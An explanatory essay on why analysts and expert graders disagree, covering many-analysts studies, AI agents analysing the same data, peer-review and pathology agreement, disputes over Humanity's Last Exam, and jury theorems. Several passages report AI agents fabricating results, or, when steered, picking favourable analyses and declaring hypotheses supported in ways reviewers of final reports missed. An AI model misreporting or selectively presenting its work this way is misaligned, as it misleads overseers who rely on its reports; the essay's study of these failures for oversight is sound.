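In the best-known many-analysts study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, and nine found no significant relationship.

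In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of their estimates, 25% were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive and 58% were not significant. But 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037 on a standardised scale, very close to zero, as Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) point out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*. In a large dataset even a tiny effect can be significant, so a small change in the analysis can change whether a result is significant while barely changing the estimate. Nearly all the teams would have agreed with an answer key that recorded "little or no effect", but only a minority with one that recorded "reduces support". Recording only the direction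 of an effect is therefore a bad choice when the effect is near zero, although it is safer for many findings that fail to replicate.

In *Nonstandard errors* (2024), Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses about financial markets. Gao and Xiao, who later repeated the exercise with AI, report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) that the 164 teams' estimates varied about as much as the standard error of a single analysis, which measures the uncertainty due to having only a sample. If both equal s, and the analysts' choices scatter their estimates evenly around what the sample shows, the variance of one team's estimate is s² + s², and its total uncertainty is about 1.4s. A 95% confidence interval that allows only for sampling error would then contain the truth about 83% of the time.

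Averaging the results of n teams reduces the variance to s²(1 + 1/n). With 164 teams this is barely above s², because averaging removes almost all the variation from analysts' choices but leaves the sampling error that all the teams share. In the earlier formula for panels, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the teams' errors. An overseer who averages many analyses therefore depends less on any one analyst's unusual choices, but can still be misled if the sample is unrepresentative by chance.

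Analysts in the natural sciences also reach different conclusions from the same data. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave one set of brain scans to 70 teams and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each of nine hypotheses. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), a many-analysts study in epidemiology, attributes the mixed results partly to different software and different ways of correcting for multiple tests. For *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams to analyse two unpublished ecology datasets. The teams generally found that blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, but their estimates of the effect ranged from large to near zero. Their estimates of how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings ranged from weakly negative to weakly positive, with some extreme outliers.

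### Do analysts' political views shift their results?

A panel of analysts cannot average out a political leaning that most of its members share. The main evidence on whether such leanings affect results comes from the immigration experiment. Before it began, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the answers to sort 71 of the teams into pro-immigration, moderate and anti-immigration groups. Pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration raised support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams that it lowered support. After adjustment for the teams' disciplines, skills and size, the gap between these two groups' estimates was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Five design choices, such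 as whether to measure immigration as the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving each year, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

However, only nine teams were anti-immigration, and the gap was much smaller before adjustment. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a difference of 0.033, which the adjustments raised to 0.085. Borjas and Breznau say the effect is large and significant because of the adjustment for discipline.

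Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) criticise that adjustment in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. The adjustment compares teams with others in the same disciplinary category, so a team alone in its category drops out. They argue that this effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once those teams are included. They call the exclusion a coding error. Borjas and Breznau reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no such error and that their conclusions need no correction.

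The dispute has itself become a small many-analysts study. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a lenient 10% threshold. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant effect in only three, the original analysis and two close variants. Each pair decided which versions were reasonable, so counting versions can't settle the dispute.

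The evidence that politics shifted the results is weak because the effect depends so heavily on one adjustment, but too few anti-immigration teams took part for the study to be strong evidence that politics had no influence. In the football study, Silberzahn and colleagues found that analysts' prior beliefs did not readily explain the differences between their results.

### Vague questions and poor analyses

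Even if all these figures are accurate, they may not show that competent experts disagree. The organisers may have asked vague questions, which the analysts interpreted differently but answered correctly, or some of the analyses may have been bad.

There is good evidence that vague research questions contribute to disagreement. Sociologists who re-examined the football study found four different interpretations of its question. For example, "Do dark-skinned players get more red cards?" and "Would a referee treat two players differently for the same foul?" call for different statistical adjustments. Aczel and colleagues consider ambiguity a plausible cause of disagreement but could not test this in their own study.

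In an especially clear case from Gao and Xiao's experiment, AI analysts estimated how trading volume in a large American stock fund had changed from 2015 to 2024. Those who measured volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6% a year, and those who counted shares found that it fell by about 5% a year. Both can be right, because the share price rose. The choice of measure alone explained 95% of the variation in the answers, and analysts who made the same choice agreed almost perfectly.

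More precise wording does not always help this much. When the same analysts estimated whether the market had become more efficient, many used autocorrelation, a measure of how far one price movement predicts the next. Some kept its sign, positive or negative, and others used only its size, a choice that no plain-English wording of the question would have settled. The median estimate was −0.6% a year in the first group and +1.6% in the second.

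Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested tighter instructions. They told AI analysts exactly which quantity to estimate, for instance the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, but the analysts still reached conflicting conclusions. They then gave the analysts the written specification of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around that team's result. This suggests that instructions can remove most of the disagreement if they also specify the statistical model and the adjustments, though the researchers tried only one specification. Whoever writes such instructions makes most of the choices that determine the answer, so analysts who follow them will agree even if those choices are poor.

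The evidence that poor analyses cause the disagreement is weaker. Silberzahn and colleagues found that other analysts' ratings of a team's work did not account for the variation in results, and Gould and colleagues found much the same in ecology. In a subset of Aczel and colleagues' reanalyses that peers had rated, 73% of the 74 rated high-quality reached the original conclusion, compared with 84% of the 25 rated medium-quality. A difference that size could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that better analysts converge. However, a later analysis of Silberzahn and colleagues' football study found that teams produced more similar results when their peers had more confidence in them.

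Peer ratings may partly measure how conventional an analysis is. In the immigration experiment, reviewers who saw only descriptions of the methods gave moderate teams the highest scores. Borjas and Breznau caution that the usual approach can be rated highly without being closer to the truth. If so, selecting the best-rated analyses would produce more agreement, but some of that agreement would come from shared habits.

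The sceptic is therefore right about much of the disagreement on numbers, and an overseer can reduce that part by stating exactly what the answer key measures. The rest comes from choices where the available evidence doesn't show that either side is more competent. The causes of disagreement are often hard to trace even afterwards. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the factors Breznau and colleagues identified in the immigration study left 95.2% of the variance unexplained.

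### Do AI analysts agree with one another?

Separate runs of the same AI system also make different choices, so developers cannot avoid the problem by giving the data to an AI system. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that two AI agents can reach different conclusions about the same task from the same data, and recommends running any analysis with models from at least two providers.

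Bertran and colleagues used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets: the football data, an experiment on whether AI assistance speeds up programmers, and American surveys on television news and political opinions. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. The analyses that passed still disagreed, and their estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive.

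*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 20 human teams on the immigration question, running each agent 20 times. Claude Code tried about three times as many statistical models per run as Codex or the human teams. The estimates were broadly similar in all three groups, and the most common result in each was an effect indistinguishable from zero. On this question, at least, the AI agents were about as good a source of estimates as the human teams, and their methods were no more uniform.

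AI analysts may share blind spots. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents a version of Menkveld and colleagues' task. All 150 fitted the same general kind of trend line, and none tried the approach based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams had used. The wording of Gao and Xiao's task may have encouraged this. Methods also varied by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used autocorrelation, whereas every agent running on Claude Opus used the variance ratio. A panel of copies of one model could therefore agree simply because its members tend to choose the same methods.

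After the agents reviewed one another's work in writing, 42% changed how they measured something, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same measure. Much of this was imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. An overseer who saw only the narrower spread might have taken it as evidence that the agents had found the right method.

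### Steering an AI analyst towards an answer

Researchers can assign beliefs to AI analysts and see what changes, whereas with human analysts they can only observe the beliefs people already hold. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts five different sets of instructions. Some described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and others told the analyst to look for results that supported it. Describing it as plausible made only a modest difference. But the share of analysts that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher on one dataset, and 66 on another, among those urged most strongly to find support than among those told it was implausible. The auditor caught many of the worst analyses, but those that passed still favoured the requested answer.

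Alizadeh and colleagues found that the bias can enter after the calculations. When they told the agents to choose the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 under neutral instructions, though its estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code had often written down in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. It did so less often under the biased instructions, and in at least 10 of the 12 runs without such a rule, it declared the hypothesis supported. A developer could guard against this by fixing the rule beforehand and having a program apply it to the estimates.

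In that study, merely telling the agents that they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies did not shift their average estimates, and any change in their verdicts could have been due to chance.

By contrast, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that the effects Claude Code agents reported leaned towards their assigned beliefs on all four questions tested. The questions concerned immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. The instructions gave different agents opposing beliefs, each stated in a short paragraph, and asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at earlier results as it went, and picked one of the hundred to report.

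On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% of the gap Miao and colleagues calculated for human teams. That comparison is unreliable because the human gap comes from the experiment that Auspurg and Brüderl are arguing about. A better test used shuffled data in which immigration had no real connection to attitudes to welfare. The two sides still reported opposite effects, so the difference must have come from how they chose their analyses.

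The logs show almost no gap after the first round between agents with opposing beliefs. The gap widened as they saw results and decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. When a simple model suggested that immigration reduced support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent treated this as a consistent finding, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added more adjustments. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

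This may explain why Alizadeh and colleagues saw so little effect. They averaged all the estimates from each run, whereas Miao and colleagues looked only at the result each agent chose after a long search. The two groups also used different models and instructions, so the explanation is uncertain. If it is right, an overseer would be better protected by asking for every estimate than by asking for the best one.

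Reviewing only the final reports would not have caught the problem. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and Miao and colleagues based their main results on only those. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields checked a sample of 40 reports, and most reviewers found no major error in 31 of them. The reviewers were judging whether each analysis was acceptable, which it usually was, and could not see the other 99 analyses that the agent had tried.

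Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value to expose this kind of selection. It is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents carry out many analyses and record them all. If the human teams in the immigration study had picked their analyses at random from that collection, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Selective reporting may explain some of the excess, but people could also be using methods that the agents rarely try.

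Alternative analyses are now cheap enough to run before a finding is added to an answer key. Gao and Xiao had AI agents list alternative analyses for ten published papers, discard those they judged invalid and run a selection of the rest, at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper. The agents reproduced every original estimate. But for eight of the ten papers, the main result kept its direction and stayed statistically significant in fewer than half of the alternatives, and for two of those eight it did so in none. The ten papers were not a random sample, and the agents often used stricter significance tests than the original papers. Gao and Xiao warn against treating such results as automatic verdicts on a paper, because the agents can make mistakes and the results leave out any analysis the agents didn't think of.

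## How far do experts agree when they grade work or write answer keys?

When analysts reach different conclusions from the same data, a third person can rerun their code and compare their choices. An expert who grades a research plan or medical advice leaves much less to inspect, so developers often test such grades by checking whether a second expert gives the same one. Scientists have run this test on peer review, where specialists judge work in their own field.

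### Peer review, run twice

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers, about a tenth of all submissions. The committees agreed on 123 papers, accepting 22 and rejecting 101, and disagreed on the other 43 (26%). Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The two committees agreed on 74% of papers, but much of that agreement arose because both rejected most papers. Each accepted about 26%, and two committees that chose that share at random would agree on about 61% of papers. The actual agreement was only a third of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.33.

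The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that rerunning the review would again have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, followed its papers for seven years. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among accepted papers, but some among rejected ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention more than truth, so this is indirect evidence. If the finding carries over to AI oversight, expert graders might be able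 to filter out bad work but be poor at judging which of two decent answers deserves the higher reward.

Reviewers of grant applications agreed less. Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 applications for cancer research (*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 2018). Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than two reviewers' scores for different applications. But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, 16 at the first attempt. The reviewers therefore had few weak ones to agree about, and even good judges often disagree when applications are nearly equal in quality.

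### Breast biopsies

Medical diagnosis is a cleaner test, because a biopsy slide either shows cancer or doesn't. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015), 115 American pathologists each diagnosed 60 cases. Three experienced specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each case, and the pathologists matched it 75% of the time.

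Agreement varied widely by diagnosis. The pathologists matched the panel on 96% of invasive cancers but on only 48% of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. In a follow-up, they estimated that about 92% of diagnoses would match the panel's if the mix of cases were the same as in ordinary practice. An agreement rate therefore depends on the cases as well as the experts, and a rate from a hard set should not be applied to an easy one.

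The reference diagnoses were uncertain too. Before discussing the cases, the three panel members all agreed on only 75% of them, and a member's first diagnosis matched the panel's final one 90% of the time. When a pathologist and the panel disagree about atypia, the slide alone may not be enough to tell who is right.

### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

Under strong assumptions, an agreement rate can be converted into an estimate of accuracy. Suppose that two judges answer a question with two possible answers, that each is right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

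A = a² + (1 − a)²

and solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The formula has a second solution, with a minus sign before the root. Judges agree on 77% of questions whether they are right 87% of the time or only 13%. Choosing 87% assumes that the experts are right more than half the time.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, because judges with similar training share some mistakes. The table shows how far accuracy falls below the simple formula's result if all the judges make the same mistake on 5% or 10% of questions and err independently on the rest.

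| Agreement rate | Accuracy if errors are independent | If judges share a mistake on 5% of questions | If judges share a mistake on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 52% | impossible |
| 68% | 80% | 75% | 69% |
| 71% | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| 77% | 87% | 82% | 76% |
| 83% | 91% | 86% | 80% |

The "impossible" entry arises because the rate of agreement limits how often judges can share a mistake. Judges who shared a mistake on 10% of questions and tossed coins on the rest would already agree 55% of the time. Shared mistakes must therefore be rare in this model when agreement is low, but they can be much more common as agreement rises.

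The formula can overestimate accuracy even when judges share no misconception. If everybody gets the easy half of the questions right and guesses on the hard half, two judges agree on 75% of questions and are right on 75%, but the formula would put their accuracy at 85%. Real tests nearly always mix easy and hard questions, so the column for independent errors is best read as an upper limit.

For two judges with different accuracies, a and b, the formula becomes

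2A − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Agreement rates can help estimate accuracy when one judge is a model. GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, includes tasks such as writing legal briefs and engineering plans. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues report that human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, and that an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If errors were independent, the human graders would be right about 82% of the time and the automated one about 75%, so a five-point gap in agreement would correspond to a gap of about eight points in accuracy. These accuracy estimates are rough because graders could also declare a tie.

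The same issue arises in HealthBench, the medical test with criteria written by physicians, where graders judge whether an answer meets a single criterion. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians. In five of seven subject areas, the model matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. This supports using the model as a cheap substitute for one physician. It is weaker evidence that the model's verdicts are correct, since physicians disagreed with one another and the model may have learned their habits along with their knowledge.

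### Ten researchers judge AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far researchers agree on which of two AI safety research proposals is better. The aim was to test whether AI models have good research judgement, and the only answer key was the opinions of people in the field.

In one study, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, three per question. One question was how to find attacks that a safety test's designers had not thought of. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety graded the proposals. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal.

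At this stage, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, which Baig and colleagues describe as about the same as random choice. By the formula, each researcher would be right about 62% of the time at best.

The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, spending an hour on every five questions, and its members revised their scores. To see whether this had helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This was sensible because two people who have just persuaded each other will agree whether or not they are right.

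Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Across all levels of confidence, agreement went from 53% to 49%, a change well within the range of chance. It rose only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these were fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For medium-confidence judgements, it fell from 49% to 42%. The 68% figure is based on 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 11 points either way, and more in practice because the same people and proposals appear repeatedly. Discussion may have helped the researchers recognise which of their opinions were sound, but there is too little data to be sure.

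Agreement also rose when a confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. It rose to 83% for proposals answering the same question, though that figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons, and from 64% to 79% for proposals answering different questions.

Baig and colleagues built the final test from these clearer cases. They kept a pair of proposals only when one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. Without that limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs involving 50 of the 135 proposals. They used the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer for each pair.

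Most of the 92 pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both. To estimate how far other people would agree with the answer key, Baig and colleagues randomly drew one score for each proposal from the two scores given by the other pair of researchers. The proposal with the higher score matched the answer key 77% of the time. They also made a stricter comparison, using only the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals, and found 83% agreement. With so few pairs, the difference between 77% and 83% could easily be due to chance.

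Ties change the agreement rate expected by chance. If two researchers choose at random and neither ever gives a tie, they agree half the time. If one of them scores a fifth of the pairs as ties, and each tie counts as a disagreement, they agree only 40% of the time, so a rate of 53% would be a sign of skill. Baig and colleagues treat 53% as random, which makes sense only if the comparison leaves ties out. They say they left ties out of the 77%, which they checked on 85 pairs. If the seven missing pairs counted as disagreements, the rate would be about 71%, and the chance level would be 46%. The final answers beat chance either way.

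### What filtering for agreement changes

The filter discarded pairs based on the confidence and scores of the researcher who supplied each answer, not on whether other researchers disagreed, so it did not guarantee a high agreement rate. But Baig and colleagues chose the filter's rules after seeing which ones raised agreement in the same small dataset, so a new group of researchers might agree somewhat less than 77% of the time.

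The filter also changed the difficulty of the task. If the other researchers had been right on only 62% of the chosen pairs, as the first round suggested, even a perfect answer key would have matched them only 62% of the time. If their errors were independent of those in the key, 77% agreement means they were right on at least 77% of these pairs. So the filter kept pairs that most researchers found easier, or pairs on which they shared preferences, right or wrong. It removed the kind of close call an overseer faces when choosing between two promising proposals.

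Some of the original disagreement came from ordinary mistakes. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time and better preparation could remove many of these errors. The largest category, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new models. Doing the research could settle those. In another 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and no experiment would show which weights are correct.

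All these figures measure preferences. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which produced useful results, so the test cannot reveal a bias that the field shares, such as a liking for fashionable methods. A related experiment suggests that ideas can be rated differently once they are carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out ideas for research on language models, some written by experts and some by an AI. Reviewers had preferred the AI's ideas on paper. When reviewers judged the completed projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell further than scores for the experts' ideas, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures.

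The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the answer key on 60% of the 92 pairs. If the key is 87% accurate and errors are independent, the model's true accuracy is about 64%, and a model with perfect judgement would score only 87%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the gap between Fable 5's 60% and the 77% scored by the researchers' colleagues is reasonable evidence that Fable 5 predicted the researchers' preferences less well, though the colleagues had the benefit of a discussion. It is much weaker evidence of who would pick the better research.

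### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Some disagreement over research proposals is unavoidable because they have no agreed answers, but exam questions are supposed to have them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 very difficult academic questions with short, definite answers, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Developers soon used the set widely to compare leading models.

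In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, used its own AI tools and human experts to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published papers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting less than a second, and theory suggests it would not be a gas at room temperature.

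The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), replied in the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions like the one FutureHouse criticised. The 18% rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed. Most of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's therefore seems to come from the rule for counting a dispute.

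The makers have a fair case for using several reviewers. They describe reviewers who changed the verdict on a question by finding a decades-old paper that their colleagues had missed. They also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own unpublished laboratory experience, which a search of the literature cannot confirm. But this also means that an outsider cannot show such an answer to be wrong, so a developer has to take one person's word for it. And their overall audit, in which students from leading American universities worked through a sample of 200 questions, routed each suspected error among the students, the organisers and the question's author until they reached consensus. An author defending a question has an advantage in that kind of discussion. (Phan and colleagues give the sample size as 300. In either case the margin of error on 15.4% is four or five points.)

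The way the makers chose questions also made wrong answer keys more likely. They accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. A model that gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key is marked as failing, so nearly every such question passes this check. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%. Expert reviewers were supposed to remove them, but they did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Any test built from questions that models get wrong will concentrate errors in the same way unless someone checks the answers independently.

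### A revised question is not always a wrong answer

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, later went through the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They kept 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. These categories do not mean that only 27% of the exam was sound.

Zhai and colleagues checked each item's question, final answer and written explanation, and revised the item if any of the three had a fault. Some faults were as small as a misprinted formula, and an explanation with a missing step can still lead to the right answer. A fault in the explanation doesn't affect a model's score, because graders use only the question and the final answer.

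The results from Zhai and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many revisions affected scores. On text-only questions with a changed question or answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38.0 percentage points after the revision. On the full text-only exam, it rose by 9.95 points. If its scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of that exam. The same calculation gives almost exactly the same share for four of the other six models in the comparison, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Since Zhai and colleagues revised 46% of all items, more than two-fifths of the revisions appear to have corrected only the explanation. The 26% also includes questions that they clarified without changing the answer, so the share of answers they found to be plainly wrong is lower.

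The true error rate could be higher or lower, depending on the uncertain items. Zhai and colleagues labelled an item uncertain when experts could not agree, or when deciding required knowledge or sources that they did not have. Among the items that failed the first check, they judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology answers to be wrong, and left few in either subject undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers.

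Even a corrected answer can depend on how an expert reads the question. One item concerned a technique in which a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft would be accepted if both models were identical. The original answer was "less than 1", which is what happens on a real machine because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm in theory.

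The large rise in models' scores on the changed questions is encouraging, but it does not independently prove that the new answers are right. Zhai and colleagues used several leading models to flag suspicious answers and suggest corrections, and human experts made the final decisions. If those models share a misconception with the models being tested, a wrong correction based on it would also raise scores. An overseer could guard against this by having specialists who have not seen any model's answer solve a sample of the revised questions from scratch.

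## When is a scientific consensus more reliable than a single study or expert?

Each answer in Humanity's Last Exam depended on its author and a handful of reviewers. A scientific consensus can draw on thousands of specialists and decades of experiments, so it should be wrong less often. This advantage is greater when the specialists reached their view separately, from different evidence, than when they all relied on the same few studies.

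### Why many judges can beat one

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters on a yes-or-no question err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, if 101 independent experts are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

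The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people's votes are rarely independent, even when they vote in secret and never speak to each other. Hawks points out in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* that researchers in a field tend to have the same advisors, funders and reviewers, so they choose similar questions and tests.

A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann assumes that experts do well on most questions but that their shared evidence is misleading on some. Suppose the evidence is good for 90% of questions, on which each expert is right 70% of the time, and misleading for the other 10%, on which each is right 30% of the time. One expert is then right on 66% of all questions, and the majority of eleven experts is right on 84%. Adding more experts can never raise the majority above 90%, because a large group gets nearly all the questions with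 misleading evidence wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts this as "the group cannot beat the facts". An overseer who already has eleven experts could therefore gain at most six points by adding others who have read the same papers. To do better, the overseer would need new evidence on the questions where the existing evidence is misleading.

### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

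When experts give numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much their shared errors cost. If n experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. The formula comes from setting the error variance of such a panel, s²(r + (1 − r)/n), equal to s²/k, the variance for k independent experts, and solving for k.

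For 100 experts with a correlation r of 0.3, the effective number of independent experts is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
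| 0.55 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) described these upper limits as "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that, in practice, consulting many experts often isn't worth the cost, though it notes that agreement between judges varies widely between fields.

Real panels can have correlations this high. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert aggregation with dependence*, used 28 panels whose members had estimated some quantities with known true values, along with the unknown ones of interest. They recorded whether each expert's estimate of a known quantity was too high or too low, then calculated how often experts erred in the same direction. Among eight experts on how pollutants disperse in air, the average correlation was 0.55. Among five investment managers forecasting office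 rents, it was 0.32. If the sizes of their errors were correlated as strongly as the directions, the eight experts would be worth 1.6 independent ones and the five managers 2.2.

Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels, fewer than they say many people would have expected. But their test had little power when there were few known quantities to compare. It found significant dependence in 10 of the 11 panels tested on at least 19 known quantities, compared with 2 of the 15 tested on fewer. Dependence is therefore probably common but missed when panels are tested on few quantities.

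Lundberg shows that if there is no restriction on how votes depend on one another, a majority vote of even an infinitely large group may be no more reliable than one member, and adding members can make it less reliable. A large bloc of poorly informed people who vote alike can outvote a few who know the answer.

Discussion makes experts' errors more alike, but it can also make each expert more accurate. When a geologist points out a flaw in a colleague's dating method, their views become less independent and probably better. The formula covers only the first effect, so it works well for a survey of experts who have all read one influential paper, but less well for a field whose members have spent twenty years trying to refute each other.

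### What makes agreement a sign of knowledge?

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that people may infer a claim is true from specialists' agreement only when shared knowledge is the best explanation for that agreement. The specialists might instead have agreed because of luck, a shared bias, or a motive for presenting a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a report on the effects of atomic radiation that concealed their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

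Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- The specialists share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions about what they are studying, so that they are really agreeing on the same thing.
- Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The people who agree are socially diverse, for example in who employs and funds them.

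Miller uses an imaginary case to argue that a reliable consensus needs varied people as well as varied evidence. In this case, surveys of patients and chemical studies of smoke both suggest that passive smoking is harmless, and all the specialists accept this. Then someone discovers that tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. In the formula, a common funder raises the correlation between studies even when their methods have nothing in common.

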